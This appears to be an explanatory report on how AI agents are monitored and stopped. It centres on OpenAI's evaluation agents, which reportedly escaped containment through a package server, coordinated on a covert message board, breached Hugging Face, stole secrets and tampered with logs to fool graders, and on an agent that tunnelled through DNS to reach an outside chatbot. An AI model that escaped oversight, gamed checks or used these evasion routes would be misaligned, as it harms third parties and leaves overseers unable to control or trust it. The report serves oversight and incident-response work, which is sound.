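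OpenAI has published no estimate of how many cases the search misses. No person sees a case that the AI reviewers discard in any of the three rounds. If each round kept 90% of the real cases that reached it, the three rounds together would keep about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). OpenAI could measure the loss by planting known cases, such as the Medicare intrusion, among the records and counting how many pass all three rounds.

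Outsiders provide another check. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced agents to other sites. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so an alarm set at 20 edits a day would have caught the agents with almost no false alarms, though a site that quiet often has nobody to receive the alarm.

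### When the test itself has the wrong boundary

Anthropic and Google had similar cases in security tests, where attacking computers is part of the task. Such a test is safe only if the targets belong to the exercise. If whoever sets it up leaves a route to the internet open or lists a real company's address as a target, the agent can attack the company while following the rules as written, and a tripwire that uses the same target list won't trigger.

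On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face intrusion the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government systems. He also said Anthropic would notify the authorities of any such case within days.

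Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies in May, during a security test run by the company Irregular. bzh.life calls this the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself, but some of Anthropic's cases were apparently earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* says Gemini got in by guessing login details. Guesses usually fail many times before one works, so the companies' own login systems could have raised an alarm even though the testers' boundary was wrong.

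In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. It deliberately allowed them to use the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

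Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 14%. This rate doesn't show how often ordinary products misbehave, because the test removed protections that customers' agents have. The number of actions is more useful here, because an alarm that stopped each of the ten runs at its first unauthorised action would still have let ten of the 19 actions happen. The institute could have prevented those ten only by blocking them before they took effect.

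The article does not explain how the institute noticed the actions. By October the institute had described real-time monitoring as one of its additional protections, which suggests that investigators found at least some of the actions in the records afterwards. The maintainer's judgement is the only check known to have stopped one of the actions.

### Boundaries nobody wrote down

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or attacker. To apply that definition, someone must be able to say what the limits were. Arora makes the same point about alarms, saying that a monitor can "only be as good as the boundary it checks against".

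In the Medicare case, OpenAI intended the models to use published statistics, but a program would need more specific rules to enforce that. Two simple ones would be that a research agent must never write to an outside system and must never use a credential that its overseer did not issue. OpenAI's September statement describes the four Australian sites in enough detail to roughly test both rules, along with Arora's.

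| Site | What the agents did | Refusal, then another route | Writing to an outside system | Credential not issued for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Got around obstacles, retrieved internal files and wrote files | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm, unless the agent used the credentials it retrieved |
| AIHW | Failed to bypass access controls and downloaded apparently public data through outside services | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
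| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics | No refusal described | No alarm | Alarm |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Received settings and logs through a public crime map | No refusal described | No alarm | Unclear, because the map gives credentials to every visitor |

Each rule catches cases that another misses, but all three could miss the crime map case. The agents used a public tool that let them retrieve more than its owners probably meant to publish, and an outside agent had no way to look up what the owners intended. OpenAI still could not say how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible, because that depends on the policies of the agency that holds it.

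The rule against writing can also interfere with legitimate work. Many websites require visitors to submit a form before showing results, and a monitor could misclassify that as writing. An agent that books meetings or files bug reports has to write to outside systems. To allow these actions, the overseer has to list the permitted sites, which is practical for a booking agent but not for one that searches the whole web.

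The boundary of a closed security test is small enough to check completely. Before the test begins, someone who did not set it up can confirm who owns each address on the target list. A harmless program inside the test environment can then try to reach an address not on the list. The firewall should block the attempt, and someone should receive an alarm. If the attempt succeeds, the testers have found an open route before an agent could use it.

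## OpenAI and Hugging Face: alarms that did not stop the agents

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and moved through its systems for more than two days. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour in late May, and alerts on 27 June and 5 July had led them to the same package server the agents later used in the attack. Each time, the agents either kept running or were running again within days.

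This happened while OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a flaw, to test how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran the models without the classifiers, system prompts and Auto-review that protect its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations either. An internal research model, never intended for release, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents used the package server, which supplies software to machines without internet access, as a message board and reached the internet through flaws in it. They then used exposed credentials and other flaws to search Hugging Face for answers to their tasks.

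### Eight weeks of signals

The times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Alarm or response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team noticed message-board use and disallowed internet access at around this time |
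| 26 June, 20:15 | Gained administrator access to the package server | None reported that day |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert, after which the evaluation continued |
| 4 July, late | Overloaded the package server until it failed | An alert on 5 July, then repairs |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | None reported |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Started a new message board | None reported |
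| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran commands in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service | None reported |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server | Signals at Hugging Face that nobody connected at the time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | As above |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action at Hugging Face | Its security team had cut network access |
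| 19 July, 12:03 | Made unusual requests inside OpenAI's network | An alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Read 956 stored secrets | The investigation was under way |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Were still running | Responders began stopping the evaluation |

OpenAI does not say how the team that noticed the behaviour in late May responded. Training continued, and the research model learned its habits while both the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply as the run went on. Waiting therefore gave the agents more practice at this behaviour.

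The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program contacts many points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to leave messages for one another and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One possible reason is that a test that asks agents to attack software will produce scans, and Snowflake's reviewers found that authorised security work often looks like an attack. But the responders had already established that the agents were attacking the server that supplied their software, which was not one of their targets.

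The 5 July alert worked more like a dead-man's switch. The package server had stopped working, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account while restoring it. By then, the agents had held administrator access for nearly nine days. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect.

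These repairs to the server were sensible, but they did not change the agents' tasks or habits. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

There were also smaller warning signs. On 6 July the rebuilt server refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from the internet, and it then got out through the package server. After the Medicare case, Arora had suggested an alarm for when an agent is refused access and then takes another route, which would have covered the 9 July case. OpenAI mentions no alarm for either event.

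### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. Its later and longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is less flattering. According to noze's summary, several layers of security software produced signals, but nobody raised their severity as they should have, and the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the company correlated the signals late.

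The company probably detected the intrusion more than a day and a half after the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected it "earlier this week". Taken literally, that means Monday 13 July at the earliest, about 43 hours after the agents first obtained the secrets. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 that Monday, so cutting them off took at most about 14 hours after somebody recognised the attack.

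Unlike Crane, who had nine seconds, the staff at Hugging Face had time to act. According to OpenAI, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran the first command on Saturday afternoon. If an alert had reached a responder within a few minutes, that person could have spent an hour working out what was happening and still prevented most of the intrusion.

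Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages somebody within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends. The 19 July alert came just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, though OpenAI does not say that staffing slowed its response.

The signals were also hard to read. The agents sent instructions through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own datasets, so an alarm for disreputable addresses would not have gone off. They encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding.

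An alarm triggered by damage might also have failed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action. A deletion counter would have limited the loss of 48,000 files in an earlier case, but here it would have recorded no deletions.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without help from OpenAI. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its staff were delayed when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, because the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run themselves. A company that plans to use AI during an incident should test it on an old attack log first.

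But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. The agents were on OpenAI's computers, where they kept running for another six days and turned to OpenAI's internal network.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet realised that the company's own agents were responsible.

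The alert two days later didn't reveal it either. It flagged unusual requests from the package server's accounts, and responders had to work out that an ExploitGym run was causing them. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Less than halfway through that period, the agents read the 956 secrets, and about an hour later they took full control of an underlying machine. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

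OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alarms normally requires a pause within half an hour. A pause that fast would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Nobody yet knew which cyber evaluation was responsible, so the pause would have had to cover all of them on suspicion, but that seems a minor disruption for evaluations.

The earlier missed activity also made that Sunday worse. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its credentials, and OpenAI reports no alarm for the theft. Some of the key material stayed in a part of the server that any agent could read. On 19 July, a different model's agents in a separate run found it and used it to make themselves administrators.

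OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and wrote to Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation. The attack had therefore never set off an alarm at OpenAI. Staff discovered it because other agents later did something suspicious on OpenAI's own systems.

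### After the sensor credentials leaked

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Each sensor is a small program that records what happens on one machine and reports it to the tool. The tool uses the sensor's credentials to check that its reports are genuine.

Depending on the product, an agent might be able to use them to send false reports in a sensor's name or to disconnect the sensor. OpenAI's technical report does not describe the agents doing either. Even so, silence from a sensor had been reasonable evidence before 14:43 that nothing had triggered its rules, and after that it could also mean that an agent had interfered. Similarly, if the invoice agent got hold of the password that its server uses to send heartbeats, punctual heartbeats would no longer show that the server was healthy.

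The 12:03 alert can be trusted because it came before the leak. For the period after the leak, the overseer needs records that nobody could have altered with the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had something like this in its network flow logs, which record how much data moves between machines, and used them to rule out a bulk copy of one of its databases. After such a leak, a company should replace the credentials, reinstall the sensors and then run a harmless scan on each machine to see whether the alert arrives. Until then, it should treat what happened during hours without alerts as unknown.

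There is some evidence that these agents would falsify a record if it helped them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they tried to tamper with logs so that the automatic scorer would accept cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the same review found that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. However, OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements may be compatible if the agents put false material into their transcripts while the logs kept elsewhere stayed intact. Either way, the attempts are a good reason to keep a second copy of the record.

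### Who knew what

By early July, people at OpenAI had most of the facts they needed, but no one person seems to have had them all.

| Who | What they knew | What they apparently did not know |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team, late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | That agents would later take over the server |
| On-call staff, 27 June | The evaluation was behind the scan, and agents were using the server as a message board and stepping stone | That agents had gained administrator access the evening before |
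| Leaders of the 5 July response | Somebody or something had taken over the server | That a message board existed, or why it mattered |
| Hugging Face, by 16 July | Autonomous agents had attacked it | Which company's model was behind them |
| OpenAI, on 17 July | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face | That its own agents had done it |

The third row is the most striking because on-call staff had identified the message board only eight days earlier, yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about it. If they had known, they might have seen the outage as the result of hundreds of agents working together rather than a break-in to one server, and then asked whether the evaluation should resume at all.

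OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour must be escalated, how severe each kind is, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that none of these things was clear enough in June. Nobody was responsible for following up the late-May observation. On 27 June the on-call staff had to use their own judgement, because no written rule said that an agent attacking anything other than its target must be stopped.

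Such a rule would have been easy to write. The invoice company could say in one sentence that any attempt to reach a third system stops the agent until a named person allows it to continue. It is harder to defend the rule after it stops a useful job on a Saturday night.

Some of the agents also knew something was wrong. OpenAI quotes one that saw what others on the message board were doing to Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A few objected on the board. OpenAI doesn't mention any that told a person, and it is not clear that they had a way to do so. A simple way for agents to report a problem and stop would have been useful. It would be a poor main alarm, since most participants did not object, but one report from the hundreds of agents on the board might have been enough.

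### Alerts that make sense only together

The agents were supposed to work separately. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent might find a credential, another test it and a third use it. A monitor that checks one agent at a time picks up only separate steps, many of which look routine.

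Suppose a monitor gives every agent a suspicion score and raises an alarm above 3. Healthy agents average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and agents that are quietly cooperating score only slightly higher, with an average of 0.5. The monitor would raise one or two false alarms among 1,200 healthy agents, and seven or eight alarms among 1,200 cooperating agents. A tired reviewer could easily assume those seven or eight were false alarms too.

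Now take the scores together. If n agents each score 0.5 higher than normal, and their scores vary independently, the group stands out by

0.5 × √n

standard deviations. With 36 agents that is already 3, enough for an alarm. With 1,200 it is more than 17. According to Shivam, more than 50 agents had found the new message board within hours, so an alarm of this kind could in principle have sounded on the first day.

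However, the method depends on grouping the right agents. If only 36 of the 1,200 were cooperating and the monitor pooled all 1,200, the group would stand out by about half a standard deviation, too little to notice. The scores are also not really independent, because a failing server can make every agent behave oddly at once, just as a network outage can delay a thousand heartbeats together.

The natural answer is to group agents by what they share, which at OpenAI was the package server. After the rebuild, the agents wrote their messages as the names of new folders on that server. Agents that only needed to download software had no reason to create folders, so a new folder was a reasonable trigger for an alarm. An alarm on the first one would have sounded at 16:01 on 8 July, about two and a half days before the theft of secrets at Hugging Face. An alarm triggered when several unrelated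 runs opened the same new folder would have sounded a little later, but stray files would have caused fewer false alarms.

The overseer could also have watched agents working on unsolved tasks more closely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents stuck on these tasks had the most reason to look for another way to complete them. OpenAI could have listed the tasks before the evaluation began, but someone would have had to suspect that being stuck was a risk.

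### Would today's monitors have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach at Hugging Face. The company made this judgement after it had studied the case closely.

The agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". An attack is much easier to detect from sentences like these than from network traffic alone. The on-call staff on 27 June apparently had only the traffic and what they could trace from it.

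There are several reasons to discount the claim, though. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It doesn't say whether the deployed system behind the claim includes those improvements. If it does, the test may overstate how well the system would detect behaviour it hadn't been adjusted to find. Similarly, Dubey's checks on agents did somewhat worse on new runs than on the runs used to design them.

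"More than a day" is also vague. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page at 04:00 on 10 July would fit the claim. By then the agents had been back on the internet for 52 hours, and they had run commands in the customer's application on Modal about 20 hours earlier. The page may well have come before 04:00, but OpenAI gives no time, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have protected Modal's customer too.

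OpenAI also does not say how many other pages the monitor would have sent that week. That number matters more than usual because the agents' permitted work was hacking. OpenAI reports that the classifiers protecting its products would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But the classifiers would presumably also have flagged agents that stuck to their assigned targets, so this is little evidence that they can recognise an escape.

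A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also be persuaded by it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another posted "GO" on the message board, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input so that they can't persuade it. The outside reviewers had the same problem when they used AI models to analyse the agents' transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, said the analysis "was very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

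Paging someone does not by itself stop an agent. On 27 June, staff received a correct alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. The claim therefore needs a second assumption, that the person paged would have decided differently. That seems likely if they could see the agents' own words on the screen, but no test of the monitor can settle how a person would respond.

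A fair test would use the monitor as it existed on a fixed date, on runs its designers had not seen, including many in which the agents behaved properly. Testers would record when the monitor first paged a responder, how many pages were false alarms, and what a responder decided without knowing the outcome.

### The critics and the outside review

OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but the technical report published the same day uses "could have". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the report as a chronology of missed warnings, starting with what OpenAI knew in late May. IANS Research also criticizes OpenAI's incident response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

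OpenAI puts at least as much weight on the models' behaviour, and better-behaved agents would indeed not have set off the alarms. But the critics explain more convincingly why this intrusion was not prevented. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have left two weeks to find out what the agents were doing, and it required no advance in AI research.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI faces no charges under the main US law against computer intrusion. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped and spread across the early internet. Whatever the legal answer, the threat of prosecution would make it harder for on-call staff to decide to leave a hacking agent running. It might also make companies less willing to publish detailed timelines that outsiders could use to criticise them.

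*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside check. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because they didn't have time to read everything by hand. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies from the model but doubted they would have spotted one.

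The review's scope is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, while Redwood's copy of the review says it covers 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the late-May observation and the five and a half hours on 19 July. Even for the dates it covers, the review examined how the agents behaved and did not investigate why staff let the evaluation continue.

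A commenter on the review's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR had asked for something similar in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. In a case like this one, they would also need the on-call messages from 27 June. The Waterfall investigators could reconstruct what each controller knew in the minutes after the crash, but nobody has yet published anything comparable about the people who answered OpenAI's alarms.

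## Stopping agents when nobody answers an alarm

OpenAI's staff received correct alerts about its agents in June and July 2026, but they let one evaluation continue and took more than five hours to begin stopping another. In August the company announced rules for what should happen while people are still interpreting an alert. It was also building a rule for alerts that nobody answers.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

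OpenAI's monitors examine an agent's written reasoning, tool use and sequence of actions. According to the company's technical report, the goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

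The new rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring staff to pause an evaluation after a severe alert unless they have evidence that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was true, so if it counted as severe, the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue would have had to pause it.

The two periods can add up to an hour, not counting the time a monitor takes to recognise the problem. Fortune (2026), reporting the first announcement on 18 August, described the pause rule without limiting it to severe alerts. OpenAI's post eight days later limited the rule to such alerts, so a less serious alert may have no deadline.

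The rule also fails if the paged person is asleep, because nobody judges the alert or pauses the run. OpenAI was therefore working on infrastructure to end an evaluation when paged staff don't respond within a short time. This is a dead-man's switch on the overseer, and the expected signal is an answer to the page. Unlike a train driver's pedal, it requires nothing from staff until an alarm sounds, so it doesn't interrupt normal work. But it does nothing about behaviour that the monitor misses.

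### What was running and what was planned

| Measure | State on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required, with some research work waiting for upgrades before it could resume |
| Pages at any hour for the most severe alerts | Running |
| A pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In force, but people had to carry it out |
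| An automatic end to an evaluation when nobody answers the page | In development |
| A company-wide tool to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task | In development |
| Decoys and automated probes | Being added |
| Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems | The end goal |

Later statements update only part of this table. OpenAI had some kind of automatic stop by 20 September, because it expected the stop to end a training run that day, but the stop failed. After California sued OpenAI in November, the company said it had added a 24-hour response team and ways to halt dangerous tasks. Neither statement shows that by December an unanswered page would have ended a run.

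The halting tool addresses a problem from July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July (UTC) but did not fully block new ones until the next day. An automatic stop does little good if the agent's work starts again on another machine.

An automated probe is a harmless program that does something a control should block or report, such as connecting to a forbidden address. If no alarm follows, the control is broken. Running probes on a schedule gives a tripwire one advantage of a heartbeat. If the invoice company's probe tries to open the payroll at 02:00 every night, the overseer expects an alarm then, and its absence means the tripwire has failed. However, a probe only tests routes that its designers or their software identified. The agent must also be unable to imitate the probe, or the overseer might dismiss a real attempt as a test.

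### Ten minutes without an answer

Suppose the invoice agent now has permission to change records, and at midnight it starts marking two unpaid invoices a minute as paid. A tripwire immediately sets off an alarm.

| Time | With an automatic stop | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The alarm sounds | The alarm sounds |
| 00:05 | The system pages the person on duty | The system pages the person on duty |
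| 00:15 | Nobody has answered, so a program revokes the agent's access | The agent continues |
| 08:00 | The morning shift finds a stopped agent and a log | The morning shift finds the alarm |
| 08:10 | Staff decide whether to restart the agent | Staff stop the agent |
| Wrong records | 30 | 980 |

The response delay falls from 8 hours 10 minutes to 15 minutes. That would be short enough to stop an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which took more than two days, but too long to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

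Waiting longer than ten minutes for an answer would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but it would also let real problems continue for longer. Paging a second person is usually better. Suppose the company gets three false alarms a week at night, and the person on duty fails to answer one in ten of them in time. About 16 healthy runs would then stop each year. If the system pages two people at once and they miss pages independently, both will miss only one page in a hundred, and fewer than two healthy runs will stop each year. If both phones rely on the same messaging service and it fails, every alarm goes unanswered and the agents stop, which is the right result because nobody can oversee them.

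It is also safer to cancel the timer only when the person chooses to continue or stop the run. If tapping "acknowledge" is enough to cancel it, a tired person can silence the phone, go back to sleep and leave the agent running until morning.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI had this problem within a month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the company's account of a training run in which an agent was supposed to use clues in a blog post to find information about a person. The agent was meant to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet.

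The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent tried other search engines directly, but those requests failed. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and searched a stored copy of that dataset for the answer. Then it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a web proxy blocked the request.

Finally it discovered that the training environment's DNS resolver, which looks up the network addresses of websites, could reach the public internet. Using a public domain service, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS lookups. The first attempts timed out, so it waited 19 seconds instead of 6 and received the reply "The capital of France is Paris". It then sent 18 more questions. In 14 of them it included clues from its task, and in the other four it asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a tunnel.

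A monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it. It is unclear which monitor it was or how soon it reacted after the first outside contact, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay. The run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, so the response delay was at least that long. This is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts. OpenAI has not said whether this alert was in that class, though getting around an internet restriction seems to fit the class's description.

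The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and OpenAI says this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch, which is fair for the automatic stop, but the manual one worked. The reviewer may have assumed the alert was not serious because the run had not stopped automatically. If so, an unreliable automatic stop was worse than none, much as the railway in New South Wales relaxed other precautions because it trusted the dead-man's pedal. An alert should show whether the automatic stop has worked, and the 30-minute limit should apply either way.

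The planned rule for unanswered pages would not have helped here, because somebody had answered the page. A timer that only a decision could cancel would have ended the run about two hours earlier. An alarm that sounds when an agent is refused and then tries another route could have sounded even earlier, since the agent turned to DNS after several failed requests and a blocked one.

OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. After the first assumption failed, the company paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other uses that involved tools. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the fix and attacked the system again in tests. The company also added blocks at two independent layers. A pause this broad makes sense if other runs used the same resolver, because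 their agents could have reached the internet the same way. OpenAI will not resume training this model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### What a wrong stop costs

A false alarm that nobody answers stops useful work. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the alarms are right and on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the chance that an unanswered alarm is real, D the damage if a misbehaving agent runs until morning, and C the cost of stopping a healthy one. Stopping is the better default if

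pD > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + D)

If a wrong stop costs the invoice company $500 in late work and a real problem costs $50,000, stopping the agent is worthwhile if at least about 1% of alarms are real. The 3.4% precision in Snowflake's review would be good enough. If the agent also serves customers and a wrong stop costs $20,000, about 29% of alarms must be real, and stopping the agent on the same monitor's alarms would cost more than it saves.

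Evaluations are a sensible place for OpenAI to start, because it can usually rerun them. A company with customers waiting may prefer that an unanswered alarm remove only the agent's riskiest permissions, such as permission to delete records or send money.

### Agents stopped halfway

Suppose the invoice agent records a payment in two steps, first marking the invoice as paid and then reducing the customer's balance. If it loses access after the first step, the customer still appears to owe the money. A database can prevent this by treating the two steps as a transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. But a transaction can't normally cover two unrelated systems, such as a database and a bank, and it can't recall an email.

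For such work, the stop can have two stages. The overseer's program first stops giving the agent new invoices and allows it 30 seconds to finish the current one. It then revokes the agent's access. An agent that is deliberately evading its limits could do more damage in those 30 seconds, so an alarm for that behaviour should skip the first stage.

The overseer also has to confirm that the stop worked. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have no access left and are doing nothing. It also recommends running drills with agents working as a team, and giving no agent access to systems until the organisation is sure the agent will stop.

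The July intrusion supports this advice. On 19 July, agents created an administrator account on OpenAI's package server. Responders deleted it more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Ten days earlier, agents had obtained one-year access tokens for the same server. Ending a run does not cancel credentials like these, so another agent could find and use them.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, raised a similar concern in May. They said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services. They called for more work on revoking credentials and on containing agents according to what they are authorised to use.

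### Permission that expires

An automatic stop triggered by an alarm works only if the alarm goes off. Access that expires unless the overseer renews it is stricter, because it needs no alarm. If the invoice agent's credential lasts an hour and the night shift leaves without warning, the agent keeps its access for at most another hour, and for half an hour on average.

Expiry also limits the damage from a forgotten credential. A short-lived token would probably have expired before PocketOS's agent found it. In May 2026, six government agencies jointly recommended short-lived credentials and removing privileges as soon as a sub-task ends, according to the security blog jcmunera.pages.dev. The invoice agent could therefore lose access to the payments database after matching the last invoice, even if it still had a report to write.

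The difficulty is that staff must keep renewing the agents' credentials. A company with 1,000 agents and hourly credentials would need 8,000 renewals in an eight-hour night. At 30 seconds each, these would take 67 hours of work, so staff would soon have a script do them. The company could let one renewal cover a group of agents doing the same job, and give agents that only read data credentials that last longer.

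A better script would renew access only when the agent's reports had arrived, its monitor was running and no alarm was open, so an agent would stop if its oversight failed. Someone could also make a separate renewal at the start of each shift to show that a person was paying attention.

Overseers can start renewing out of habit, even if they do it only once a shift. The company could require them to enter something current on the renewal screen, such as how many records the agents had changed since the last renewal, so that they have to open the log. It could also occasionally stage a case that the overseer should refuse to renew. If overseers renew those too, their renewals are not evidence of oversight.

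### When stopping is the danger

The right default depends on what happens when the agent's work suddenly ends.

| The agent's work | Danger of a sudden stop | A safer default when nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a security test | Almost none | End the run |
| Recording payments | Half-changed records | Finish the current payment, then revoke access |
| Controlling the temperature of a medicine store | Spoiled medicine | Hand control to a fixed thermostat |
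| Blocking an attack on a network | The attacker gets in | Keep the existing blocks but allow no new changes |

The third and fourth agents need a fallback that works without the agents. Somebody has to test it regularly, because if a thermostat broke months ago and nobody noticed, stopping the agent is dangerous. If no safe fallback exists, the company should have a second person on duty before it relies on the agent, or limit the agent to advising a human operator.

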